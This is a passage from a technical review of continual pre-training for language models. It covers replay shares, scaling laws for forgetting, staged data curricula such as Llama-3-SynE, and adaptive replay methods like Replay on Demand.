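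They fitted the formula to 1,500 runs, which combined five model sizes up to 1.27 billion parameters, five amounts of new text up to 30 million tokens, five replay shares from 0% to 5%, and 12 fields. The average error was 0.49%. When they fitted it only to models of up to 334 million parameters and up to 3 million tokens of new text, it predicted the loss of larger models trained on more text with an error of 0.83%. These errors are percentages of the whole loss. For a loss of 2.5, an error of 0.83% is about 0.02, which can be a large part of the increase in loss from forgetting.

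The formula for the loss on new text was A/(N^α · D^β) + E, with its own constants. It left out the replay share because shares of up to 5% had hardly affected this loss. The average error was 0.89%.

The paper's main finding is that 1% of replay is enough to prevent most forgetting, but under the formula the effect varies by field. For mathematics, B is 9,135, so a 1% share multiplies the effective model size by 92 and removes about 96% of the middle term. For Wikipedia, B is 287, and the same share removes about half. Without replay, training on mathematics also caused much more forgetting than training on Wikipedia.

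Replay cannot remove E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every field. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, which they held constant above the final rate of pre-training. Lowering the rate again at the end should therefore remove much of E.

### Later laws

The 2024 laws ignore how long the base model trained before its new training began. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, added this amount as P, the number of pre-training tokens per parameter. Their best formula for new text takes the D-CPT law, adds a term F/P^η, and replaces the exponent β with

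β · (1 − λ · P^ζ / (1 + P^ζ))

F, λ, ζ and, in the added term, η are also constants. Longer pre-training therefore changes both the lowest loss a model can reach and how quickly it learns from new text.

They pre-trained models of 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters on English and Arabic, then trained them on French with 10%, 25% or 50% replay. They fitted the formula to models with 15 and 31 pre-training tokens per parameter and used it to predict the French loss of models with 279 tokens per parameter. The average error was 0.7%, against 3.4% for the D-CPT law. Adding twenty measurements from the smallest model at 279 tokens per parameter cut the error of two simpler versions of the formula from about 2% to about 0.8%, which suggests that a few small runs at the right stage of pre-training can make up for a less suitable formula.

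Goffinet and colleagues then calculated the shortest training that would bring the French loss of the 8.1-billion-parameter model to 1.8 while raising its loss on English and Arabic by at most 2%. They got 8.9 tokens per parameter, or about 72 billion tokens, with 34% replay, a share between those they tested. As printed, their definition of forgetting compares the prediction with the formula's value at zero tokens of new training. One term is infinite there, so it is unclear which starting point they used. They also pre-trained their models on at most 279 tokens per parameter, about a seventh of the ratio for an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

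Wang and colleagues also added replay to their formula for the loss throughout a run. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the damage from the distribution shift shrank exponentially as the replay share rose, and for a given share it did not depend on model size. This conflicts with the forgetting law, in which the damage is much smaller in larger models, and the disagreement matters when extrapolating to eight billion parameters.

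### A worked prediction for eight billion parameters

Bethune and colleagues, unlike Que and colleagues, publish a table of coefficients, so a developer can use their law to calculate a replay share. For example, a developer might have 10 billion distinct tokens of legal text and a base model with eight billion parameters, and might accept a rise of 0.01 in the loss on old text, apart from the constant E.

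1. **Take the coefficients from the small runs.** For Free Law, a collection of US court opinions, A = 596, B = 263, α = 0.78, β = 0.36 and E = 0.06.
2. **Predict the damage without replay.** The middle term is 596 × (10 billion)^0.36 / (8 billion)^0.78, or 0.0448.
3. **Find the reduction needed.** Getting from 0.0448 to 0.01 means dividing by 4.48, so (1 + 263p)^0.78 = 4.48. This gives 1 + 263p = 6.84.
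4. **Solve for the share.** p = 5.84 / 263, or 2.2%, which is about 225 million tokens of old text on top of the 10 billion new ones.

The share depends heavily on the limit set for the rise. It falls to 0.7% with a limit of 0.02 and increases to 5.9% with a limit of 0.005.

The estimate depends just as much on the assumed benefit of size. The largest model in the fit had 1.27 billion parameters, and under the formula the damage falls by a further factor of 4.2 between that size and eight billion. If size stopped helping beyond 1.27 billion parameters, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues found, the damage without replay would be 0.188 and the same limit would require a 16% replay share.

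Results from larger models allow a rough check of the forgetting law. Thede and colleagues trained two models on about 12 billion tokens of legal text with 10% replay. The law predicts a rise of about 0.063 for both, nearly all of it from E, but the measured forgetting was 0.075 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.125 for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The comparison is inexact because the legal texts and learning rates differed, and because Thede and colleagues' capped measure tends to give higher figures than a plain average. Still, if 10% replay left this much forgetting, 2.2% replay is probably too little for a similar model and text.

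### Why the recommended shares differ

| Work | Base model | New text | Aim | Replay share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Up to 30 million distinct tokens, 12 fields | Prevent most forgetting | 1% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 405 million and 10 billion | Newer English text | Low average loss, with as much new text as possible | 5% |
| Que and colleagues | 1.8 billion | Chemistry | Old loss up by at most 3% | 7.6% |
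| Ibrahim and colleagues | 405 million | German | Low average loss, with as much new text as possible | 25% |
| Que and colleagues | 1.8 billion | Music, 5 billion tokens | Lowest loss on music | 26.8% |
| Goffinet and colleagues | 8.1 billion | French | Old loss up by at most 2%, French loss at most 1.8 | 34% |
| Gu and colleagues | 460 million to 3.1 billion | Finance | Old loss starts to fall within 20 billion tokens | 52–70% |

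These shares differ in large part because they were chosen for different aims. The shares of 50% and more come from requiring the loss on the old data to start falling, while the 26.8% for music is unrelated to preventing forgetting.

Ibrahim and colleagues used the same method for both shares, so the difference between them comes from the distribution shift. Gu and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind. Academic papers made up about 10% of their original training text, more than finance did, and their 460-million-parameter model needed 63% replay for papers and 70% for finance.

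Text that differs greatly from the old data can need more replay to protect old abilities, but when that text is scarce, less replay can be best for learning it. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang found that the best replay share was lower for code than for mathematics or instructions, because their general web text contained almost no code.

The laws even predict opposite effects of a larger token budget on the share of replay needed. In the forgetting law, training on more new text causes more forgetting, so keeping it under a fixed limit requires a larger share of replay. The critical share of replay, by contrast, falls with longer training, because the loss on old data has more time to peak and start falling.

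The choice of old text also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues replayed data from the model's original training set. Que and colleagues used public general text because Qwen's training data is unpublished, so their models may still have had something to learn from it. Loss on this text could therefore fall even as the models lost abilities gained from the original data.

None of the formulas has a variable for data quality, which instead affects the fitted constants. Those constants may no longer hold if a developer filters the new text more strictly or switches to a better source of old text.

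The studies also used different learning rates. Ibrahim and colleagues returned to the full pre-training rate of 0.0003, while Que and colleagues and Gu and colleagues used a peak of 0.00003. Marek and colleagues list the learning rates of both pre-training and later training among the causes of forgetting, so a mixture tuned at one rate may be wrong at another. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) gives a method for choosing the learning rate and batch size, which converts the base model's earlier training into an equivalent amount of compute, but it does not predict the mixture.

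### What the small runs leave out

The 2024 and 2025 laws predict losses, but developers usually care about abilities. Abilities are hard to measure in small runs because small models often score no better than chance on tests, which is why Kotha and Liang used loss for their 150-million-parameter models. In the legal runs of Thede and colleagues with 10% replay, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss rose by 0.125 and its accuracy on old abilities fell by 6.7 points. The relationship between loss and accuracy isn't fixed, however, as their German runs with Qwen3.5-9B showed.

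A formula for the average loss on old text can also miss serious damage to one part of it. Thede and colleagues compared categories of old knowledge in the 12-billion-parameter model after German training. Fixed replay lowered forgetting overall but left the most vulnerable categories nearly as far behind the others. A gap of 0.10 in forgetting between two categories without replay shrank only to about 0.09 with a 17% replay share and 0.08 with a 32% share. Developers can at least predict this damage by measuring the loss on each important source in the small runs and fitting a separate curve to each. This need not take many measurements. Que and colleagues got fits as good from 45 measurements per run as from 200 by measuring more often early in training, when the loss changes fastest.

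The effect of repeated text is another gap. Que and colleagues had enough data, while Bethune and colleagues trained for 12,000 steps on small datasets, making about 13 passes over the largest and 1,300 over the smallest. They kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out new text. Because D counts only distinct tokens, their coefficients for legal text predict 2.3 times as much damage from one pass over 10 billion tokens as from ten passes over 1 billion, though both runs have the same number of steps. Nobody has tested that prediction in the runs used to fit the law.

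Repeating the replay text also causes overfitting. Bethune and colleagues gave their smallest model only between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens of old text. When there was a lot of new text, training took longer and repeated the old text many times. The model overfitted the repeated passages, and its loss on other old text rose. The variety of the replay text therefore matters as well as its share of the mixture, although a developer with access to a large web collection can easily find 225 million fresh tokens.

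For an eight-billion-parameter model, the laws are most useful for narrowing the range of shares to try. The developer can then compare two or three shares from that range in short runs on the full-sized model, with the intended data and learning-rate schedule. These runs directly test the effect of model size, on which the forgetting law and the formula of Wang and colleagues disagree most.

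## Staged curricula: changing the data as training proceeds

A staged curriculum usually stays close to the original mixture at first and adds more new material later. Developers have used such recipes to improve 8- and 15-billion-parameter models with little measured forgetting. But those runs changed many things at once, and smaller experiments show that the best order depends on the learning rate.

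### Why order matters when the totals are equal

Training on the same texts in a different order can produce a different model, because each step starts from the weights left by the previous steps. Little training follows the last texts, so little can overwrite what the model learned from them. But the learning rate usually falls over a run, so late texts change the weights least.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, express part of this balance as a formula. The optimiser they study, AdamW, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a procedure known as weight decay. If ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the last step, the update from step i contributes to the final weights in proportion to

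cᵢ = ηᵢ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) · (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) · … · (1 − η_Tλ)

At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 with λ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks an update to 5% of its original size over 100,000 steps. At a rate of 0.00001, which a cautious developer might use for continual pre-training, it shrinks the update by only 2.5% over 25,000 steps. In a short run at a low learning rate, weight decay therefore gives late text little advantage, and most of the overwriting must come from the gradients of later text.

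Bergsma and colleagues measured what a model retains from each part of its training by running finished models over their training batches in the original order and recording the loss on each batch. On early batches, the models did little better than on text they had never seen. The researchers then tested whether the resulting loss curve could be used to decide where to put valuable data. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a blend rich in program code, and put the blend in a different tenth of each run. Under all three learning-rate schedules they tried, the final loss on the code-rich blend was lowest when the blend was placed where the curve was lowest.

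The best place for valuable data was not always the end of the run. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the best place was before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the curve reached its lowest point shortly before the last step. In continual pre-training of a 3.9-billion-parameter model, valuable data worked better in the middle of the run than at the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Models with a constant learning rate fitted their last batches most strongly, while models whose rate fell to zero did best on slightly earlier batches.

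### Matching the data to the learning rate

A simple calculation shows how much the schedule can matter. Suppose that 10% of the tokens in a run are new text, and that the learning rate starts at 1. Multiplying each new token's share of the run by the learning rate at which the model meets it, and adding up, gives a rough measure of how much training the new text receives:

| Learning rate | New text spread evenly | New text alone at the end |
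|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Falls linearly to zero over the whole run | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Constant, then falls to zero over the last 4% | 0.098 | 0.080 |

If the learning rate is constant, new text receives the same amount of training wherever it appears in the run. Putting it last is then better, because no later text overwrites what the model learned from it. If the learning rate falls throughout the run, new text at the end receives only a tenth of the training it would get if spread evenly. Delaying the fall removes most of this disadvantage.

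*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested such combinations in more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematical text and the rest was replay. Within each set of runs, the amounts of mathematics and replay stayed fixed and only their timing changed. When the learning rate fell throughout, the loss on mathematics was lower if the mathematics came early and mixed with replay than if it came alone at the end. When the learning rate was constant, the ranking reversed. The same reversal appeared in a mixture-of-experts model with three billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token.

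Loss on the new text was lowest when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics arrived and fell only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, the best decay for the new text took up between 10% and 40% of the time from the arrival of that text to the end of training. However, loss on the old web text rose more as the mathematics was concentrated in a pure final stage, whether the learning rate was falling or constant. A developer who wants to limit forgetting therefore has a reason to keep some replay in the final stage, even when a pure stage would give the best adaptation.

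The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, describes a simpler test. The model's developers compared two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. One schedule followed a cosine curve, and the other held the rate constant until the last 10% and then lowered it. Adding the curated data gave the best average score of the four runs, 38.10, with the constant-then-falling schedule, but slightly lowered the score with the cosine schedule. Under the cosine schedule, the learning rate had already fallen to about 12% of its peak when the curated data was introduced, and the developers suspect this was too low for the model to adapt to the change of data.

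### A two-stage recipe for a 15-billion-parameter model

The best-known staged recipe for continual pre-training uses a cosine learning-rate schedule. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) set out to improve a 15-billion-parameter Nvidia model already trained on 8 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 300 billion tokens, mostly drawn from the original training data. The only new source was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers about general knowledge, reasoning, science and code, along with some chat.

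Their recipe has two stages:

1. **General blend.** Training starts with the original sources, but with more weight on material from outside the web, such as books and scientific papers. From the web pages, it keeps only the quarter that a simple word-sequence model fitted to Wikipedia finds most predictable.
2. **Question-answer blend.** The new questions and answers enter the mixture, along with more text from areas in which the model is weak.

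The learning rate starts at 0.000045, its value at the end of pre-training, and falls along a cosine to a hundredth of that. Training switches to the second blend when the rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value. On this curve, that happens after about 71% of the run, leaving some 87 billion tokens.

Parmar and colleagues report an average over four tests: MMLU, HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion), HumanEval (writing short Python functions) and MGSM (school mathematics in Spanish, Japanese and Thai). The base model averaged 48.9. Training it on another 300 billion tokens of the original mixture raised this to 51.5, while the full recipe raised it to 56.1. The recipe improved all four scores, but MGSM, which rose from 24.9 to 46.1, accounts for almost three quarters of the gain. HellaSwag rose from 80.4 to 82.2 and HumanEval from 31.1 to 32.3.

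The moment of the switch made a clear difference:

| Learning rate at the switch | Approximate tokens left | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | MGSM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (from the start) | 300 billion | 65.0 | 78.7 | 29.9 | 37.7 | 52.8 |
| One half | 149 billion | 60.9 | 81.6 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 54.7 |
| One fifth | 87 billion | 63.8 | 82.2 | 32.3 | 46.1 | 56.1 |
| One tenth | 58 billion | 63.9 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 44.7 | 55.0 |
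| One fiftieth | 19 billion | 63.3 | 81.6 | 31.1 | 42.3 | 54.6 |

Starting the second blend immediately left the model noticeably below the base model only on HellaSwag. Parmar and colleagues had expected new sources to destabilise training at a high learning rate, and they take these results as support for introducing them late. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, a fifth was again the best switching point.

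However, these comparisons change the amount of new data as well as its position. An earlier test gave the questions and answers a weight of 10%, either throughout the 300 billion tokens or only in the last 50 billion. The late version scored 54.3 and the full-length version 53.4. But at that weight, the full-length version passes over the questions and answers almost 11 times, and the late version fewer than two. The fall in HellaSwag, also to 78.7 in this test, may therefore come from repetition rather than order. A fair test of order would have spread the same 5 billion tokens over the whole run.

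Any re-warming of the learning rate also lowered the recipe's average score, from 55.7 to between 54.8 and 55.1, and a schedule that held the rate constant before lowering it scored only 52.8. Re-warming greatly improved adaptation in the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, but their models had to learn German or a new web collection. About 90% of the text in Parmar and colleagues' second stage still came from the original sources, so their model had less to adapt to and less to gain from a higher learning rate.

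That large amount of native replay is probably also a major reason the model forgot so little. The recipe is good evidence that a developer who has the original data can improve weak areas without harming these four abilities, but much weaker evidence about teaching a new language or field, which Parmar and colleagues say is outside their aim. They also chose the blends, the final learning rate and the switching point based on scores from the same four tests, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

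### Llama-3-SynE: two stages for an open eight-billion-parameter model

In *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a model whose training data they didn't have, which is the more common situation. They trained Llama 3 8B on another 100 billion tokens to improve its Chinese and its scientific reasoning, and released the result, Llama-3-SynE, with its data and code. It is one of the most fully documented cases at this size.

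Training had two stages, whose sizes appear in an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024):

| Stage | Tokens | Chinese | English | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual adaptation | 92.5 billion | 20% | 80% | – |
| Synthetic enhancement | 7.5 billion | 10% | 70% | 20% |

Over the whole run, this comes to about 19 billion tokens of Chinese, 79 billion of English and 1.5 billion of synthetic text. The English included 12 billion tokens of code and 8 billion each of mathematics and academic papers. Much of the English text acted as proxy replay, so the replay share was close to 80%, far above the 25% that Ibrahim and colleagues chose for German. Some of it was also meant to teach the model more science.

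The synthetic text consisted of problems with worked solutions. For the scientific part, the researchers took passages from science websites and had another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write a problem and solution inspired by each. This produced about 1.6 million pairs in nine subjects.

The researchers added synthetic code to restore Llama 3's scores on two programming tests, which had fallen sharply in preliminary runs. They showed a code model examples from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, and had it generate about 1.4 million new problems with solutions. This gave Llama 3 fresh training on an ability it was losing, rather than a replay of old data.

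### Adjusting the mixture by topic

During the bilingual stage, the proportions of topics changed in response to the model's progress. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to sort web pages into 11 topics in English and a similar set in Chinese, such as law, medicine, and history and geography. After each round of about 40 billion tokens, they measured perplexity on held-out text for every topic and applied three steps:

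1. Find the change in perplexity on topic i since the previous round, Δpᵢ, and divide it by the largest change on any topic, ignoring signs: δᵢ = Δpᵢ / maxⱼ|Δpⱼ|.
2. Turn the result into a multiplier: fᵢ = 1 + α · δᵢ, with α = 0.4.
3. Multiply each topic's old share rᵢ by fᵢ, and divide by the total so that the new shares add up to one: rᵢ(new) = rᵢfᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼfⱼ.

An invented example with three topics shows the effect:

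| Topic | Old share | Change in perplexity | δ | Multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% | +0.4 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 29.6% |
| History | 30% | −0.2 | −0.25 | 0.9 | 33.3% |
| Medicine | 50% | −0.8 | −1.00 | 0.6 | 37.0% |

Mathematics got worse, and its share of the mixture grows the most. History's share also grows a little, even though its multiplier is below one, because medicine's share falls so much.

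The rule has several weaknesses as a protection against forgetting. It compares each topic with the previous round rather than with the base model, so if a topic got worse in one round and then stayed bad, it would get no extra text in the next. Because the rule divides by the largest change, some topic always moves by the full 40%, even if all the changes are tiny and mostly noise. A round takes 40 billion tokens, so the bilingual stage had room for only about two adjustments. The classifiers labelled only web pages, which made up less than half of the data, so the rule had no direct control over the separate collections of code and mathematics, and coding was what suffered in the preliminary runs. Other methods measure forgetting more often, or schedule individual examples.

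### From easy to hard

Chen and colleagues also ordered the Chinese text by difficulty, measured by the model's own perplexity, with the most predictable text first. They reasoned that Llama 3 had seen little Chinese and that an easy start would make the transition smoother. They say that starting with easier Chinese reduced the loss of English ability in preliminary experiments, but they give no numbers.

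Their published test of ordering used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and a different kind of text. They trained it on 5 billion tokens, a fifth of them synthetic, and sorted the synthetic part into ten levels of difficulty:

| Order of the synthetic text | MMLU | C-Eval | GSM8K | SciQ | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 34.6 | 14.9 | 60.3 | 9.2 |
| Easy to hard | 32.2 | 36.9 | 20.6 | 65.5 | 12.8 |
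| Hard to easy | 27.8 | 30.5 | 10.5 | 55.2 | 8.5 |

C-Eval tests knowledge in Chinese, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SciQ contains science questions. Easy-to-hard order was best on all five tests. Sorting the text by subject, whether physics or biochemistry came first, did worse than random order on most of them.

The learning rate in these runs was constant, so the last texts probably had the strongest influence on the final model. The benefit may therefore come from ending with hard text rather than starting with easy text. Training on text in random order and ending with the hardest tenth would help separate the two explanations. The result also provides little evidence about the eight-billion-parameter run, in which the researchers sorted the Chinese text but presented the synthetic text in random order, even though their evidence that sorting helped came from synthetic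 text.

### What the model gained and kept

The table compares Llama-3-SynE with its base model and with Llama-3-Chinese-8B, another model that continued from Llama 3:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama-3-SynE | Llama-3-Chinese-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese knowledge) | 49.43 | 58.24 | 50.14 |
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 51.03 | 57.34 | 51.20 |
| MMLU (English knowledge) | 66.60 | 65.19 | 64.10 |
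| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.20 | 28.20 | 3.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.40 | 60.80 | 0.80 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 72.10 | 81.00 | 1.90 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic word problems) | 89.30 | 94.10 | 0.60 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 36.59 | 42.07 | 9.76 |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 47.00 | 45.60 | 14.80 |

Llama-3-SynE improved greatly in Chinese and mathematics but fell by 1.4 points on both MMLU and MBPP, a drop small enough that chance could explain part of it. This is the strongest result so far for adapting an eight-billion-parameter model to a language in which its base model was only moderately proficient. The gains in mathematics may hide some forgetting, since the scores measure only the net change.

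Something similar may have happened in programming, where HumanEval scores rose while MBPP scores fell slightly, although both benchmarks ask for short Python programs. The synthetic LeetCode-style exercises may resemble HumanEval more closely. TinyLlama's scores fit this explanation. After 5 billion tokens without synthetic text, its HumanEval score had fallen from 10.4 to 4.9 and its MBPP score from 13.4 to 4.6. With synthetic text in the mixture, HumanEval recovered to 9.2 but MBPP only to 6.8. Scores this low are unreliable, but they suggest that the synthetic exercises restored performance on one kind of programming task more than programming ability in general.

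Llama-3-Chinese-8B suffered large losses only on tests where it has to write out a solution or a program. Its score on MAWPS, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, fell from 89.3 to 0.6. On multiple-choice tests its scores changed little, falling 2.5 points on MMLU and rising almost two on SciEval, which tests science.

A failure to produce answers in the expected form would explain much of this pattern. The model may ignore the solved examples in the prompt, put the answer where the scoring program doesn't find it, or continue past its answer, as the code-trained models of Harmon and colleagues did. After training with WebInstruct, a collection of instructions from the web, TinyLlama's scores on GSM8K, ASDiv and MAWPS fell to between 0.8 and 2.4, while its score on the harder MATH test rose from 2.8 to 7.5. That improvement on competition problems would be unlikely if the model had forgotten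 arithmetic.

Real damage may have contributed too. Unlike TinyLlama in that run, Llama-3-Chinese-8B also lost most of its MATH score and became much worse at programming. Reading its answers, or briefly fine-tuning it on a few solved problems as in the recovery test of Zheng and colleagues, could show how much ability remained. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that a staged curriculum prevents such a collapse, because the two models came from different developers and Chen and colleagues report no matching run that differs only in its curriculum.

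### Which parts of the recipe have been tested

Most of the evidence for individual choices comes from TinyLlama. Chen and colleagues used that model to compare shares of synthetic text from 10% to 40%, and settled on 20%. They also corrupted the synthetic text by changing numbers, nouns and adjectives. A corruption level of 30% did almost no harm, but scores dropped clearly when the level exceeded 50%, so apparently not all the synthetic solutions need to be correct.

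The researchers published no comparisons for other parts of the recipe at either size. They took the 1:4 ratio of Chinese to English from their earlier model YuLan, and they report no run with fixed topic proportions or the Chinese text in random order. At eight billion parameters, they report only the complete recipe, so we can't tell from its results how much the two stages, the topic rule, the ordering or the synthetic text contributed.

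Two simpler features, the large share of English text and the low learning rate, could account for much of the retention. The learning rate rose to 0.00001 over the first 10 billion tokens and then stayed there. That is a thirtieth of the peak that Ibrahim and colleagues used in most of their runs, and a low rate limits forgetting whatever the order of the data. A short final decay might have improved the model further. Comparing Llama-3-SynE with a model trained on the same 100 billion tokens in random order, at the same learning rate, would test whether the curriculum was necessary.

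### Starting before pre-training ends

Staged curricula usually introduce new material late, but some recent work recommends adding it much earlier. *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports that a model later retains its knowledge of a specialised field better when a few per cent of the original pre-training mixture comes from that field than when it is trained on the material only after pre-training. The benefit appeared for both specialised subjects and instruction following.

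Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied the same idea with three stages of training. They pre-trained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on a smaller specialised dataset, and then fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens of other data. In one series, the specialised dataset held 30, 150 or 300 million tokens about music, and the last stage used chemistry data. They also varied how much of the music data went into pre-training, from none to all of it. Even the full 300 million tokens made up only about 3% of the pre-training data.

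After the music stage, all the models were almost equally good at music, because each had trained on it until it stopped improving. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music during pre-training had forgotten less of it. A developer who tested the models before handing them over for chemistry training would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

These models had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second series in which every model saw each music token exactly once, either in pre-training or in the music stage. Moving music into pre-training now made the models worse at music immediately after the music stage, but still better at it after they had trained on chemistry. The best division therefore depends on how much further training the developer expects. Early mixing gave better tradeoffs between old and new abilities across four combinations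 of datasets, and the pattern also held in models with one billion parameters. Adding 1% replay during the second stage helped the smaller models further. In the one-billion-parameter models, it helped the specialised ability less but still protected performance on general text.

A network with two layers and no nonlinear steps offers a possible explanation of the effect. Such a network learns strong patterns first and barely learns weak ones. If a pattern specific to music has strength β in the music data, and music makes up a fraction α of the mixture, the pattern's effective strength in pre-training is αβ. Suppose β is 5 and the network learns only patterns stronger than 0.1. It learns the pattern when music is 3% of the mixture, which gives an effective strength of 0.15, but not when music is 1%, which gives 0.05.

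In this model, a pattern that is absent after pre-training can't appear later. The strength of each pattern is the product of a weight in each layer, and the gradient on either weight is proportional to the other, so if both are zero, neither changes. If pre-training leaves the network with no separate patterns for music, it can later improve on music only by altering patterns that music shares with other text, and training on chemistry overwrites those. A network that already has separate music patterns can strengthen them instead, and training on chemistry doesn't change them. Weights in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so later training can presumably still form new patterns, but less easily.

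Feng and colleagues also cite evidence that early mixing improves performance on the specialised text itself. Those experiments trained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from 300 million repeated tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. After fine-tuning on the same text, these models had a loss on it 0.8% to 2.0% lower than that of models trained on it only in fine-tuning. They also forgot less general text. Replay shares of 10% and 20% during later training on music did not close the gap. With much smaller specialised datasets, early mixing could hurt performance, because long pre-training repeated the text so often that the models overfitted.

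A released model has already finished pre-training, so anyone updating it for the first time can't use this method. Repeating pre-training with a few per cent of new text would mean training on trillions of tokens again. The nearest substitute is to spread the new text thinly through a long continual run. In the same experiments, when the music dataset held only 30 million tokens, introducing it at 1% over the last 20 billion tokens worked better than mixing it in from the start. However, that run continued from unfinished pre-training rather than from a finished model.

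Developers can still mix in data early for updates they plan to make later. A company teaching a model Chinese now and planning to add law next year could include some legal text in the Chinese run. Experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that the model might then retain its legal knowledge better through later training, but their largest model had one billion parameters and was trained from scratch.

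## Replay schedules that respond to measured forgetting

A fixed replay share treats all old text alike throughout training. Several newer methods measure the model during training and adjust the replay in response. Replay on Demand, the best tested of these, achieved better trade-offs between adaptation and forgetting, as measured by loss, than fixed shares did. But ordinary replay preserved more test accuracy on Qwen models. The evidence for the other methods is weaker.

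### What a fixed share misses

In Thede and colleagues' German runs with Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, fixed replay only slightly narrowed the gap between the sources the model forgot most and the rest. Random sampling draws on each source in proportion to its size. Mathematics textbooks, which the model forgot relatively little, therefore took up replay tokens that would have been more useful for web text.

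The need for replay also changes during a run. At the first step the model has forgotten nothing, so replay has almost no effect. Later, the model has less left to learn from the new text and more lost performance to recover on the old text. A fixed replay share, such as 20% of tokens, does not adjust to this change.

### How Replay on Demand fills a batch

Replay on Demand, which Thede and colleagues released in September 2026, has no set replay share. Old and new texts compete for places in each batch, and every candidate gets a score:

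score of a new text = ℓ_now − ℓ_specialist

score of an old text = ℓ_now − ℓ_base

Here ℓ is the average loss per token on that text, under the current model, a specialist model or the base model. The specialist is a copy of the base model trained on the new text alone until it stopped improving. Its loss estimates how well a model can learn the text, so the first score measures how much the current model has left to learn. The second measures how much the current model has forgotten.

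Subtracting a reference loss matters because choosing texts by their loss alone would fill the batch with garbled scans and random numbers, which are hard for any model.

Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw 2,048 sequences, about half of them new and half old.
2. Run the current model over all of them and calculate the scores. The reference losses come from a file prepared before training.
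3. Rank all the sequences in a single list and keep the top 1,024.
4. Train on these with the ordinary next-token loss.

An invented example with six candidates and room for three shows how the replay share emerges:

| Candidate | Reference loss | Loss at first step | Score | Loss later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: court opinion | 1.00 | 1.60 | **0.60** | 1.12 | **0.12** |
| New: contract | 0.90 | 1.30 | **0.40** | 0.92 | 0.02 |
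| New: badly scanned opinion | 2.40 | 2.65 | **0.25** | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| Old: news page | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 | 2.10 | **0.20** |
| Old: encyclopedia article | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.48 | **0.08** |
| Old: mathematics textbook | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

At the first step the current model is the base model, so every old text scores zero and the three new texts (in bold) fill the batch. Later, the news page scores highest, followed by the court opinion and the encyclopedia article, and replay makes up two thirds of the batch. The scanned opinion still has the highest loss of all six texts, but the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. The textbook stays out because the model has not forgotten it.

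In the real runs, the replay share started at zero and reached 19% to 32% towards the end. It jumped when the model began another pass over the new text, which it had partly learned by then, and when the learning rate started to fall. It averaged 21% over the whole run for Nemotron on legal text and 16% for Qwen3.5-9B on German.

A developer using this method doesn't have to choose a replay share, but the ranking still involves a value judgement. It gives 0.1 of loss from forgetting the same weight as 0.1 of loss that the model could still remove by learning. A developer who cares more about old abilities could, for example, double the old texts' scores. Thede and colleagues mention such a weight but did not test one.

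### Results with native replay

Nemotron's original training data are available, so Thede and colleagues could use native replay. All the runs on legal text in this table used 12.4 billion tokens:

| Nemotron-12B, legal text | Loss on legal text | Loss-based forgetting | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% fixed replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% fixed replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
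| 50% fixed replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Replay on Demand (21% on average) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

The new method adapted the model as well as 10% fixed replay did, with 43% less loss-based forgetting and an accuracy drop of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. But it also used twice as much replay. Compared with 20% fixed replay, it reduced loss-based forgetting by only 13% and the accuracy drop by only 0.6 points.

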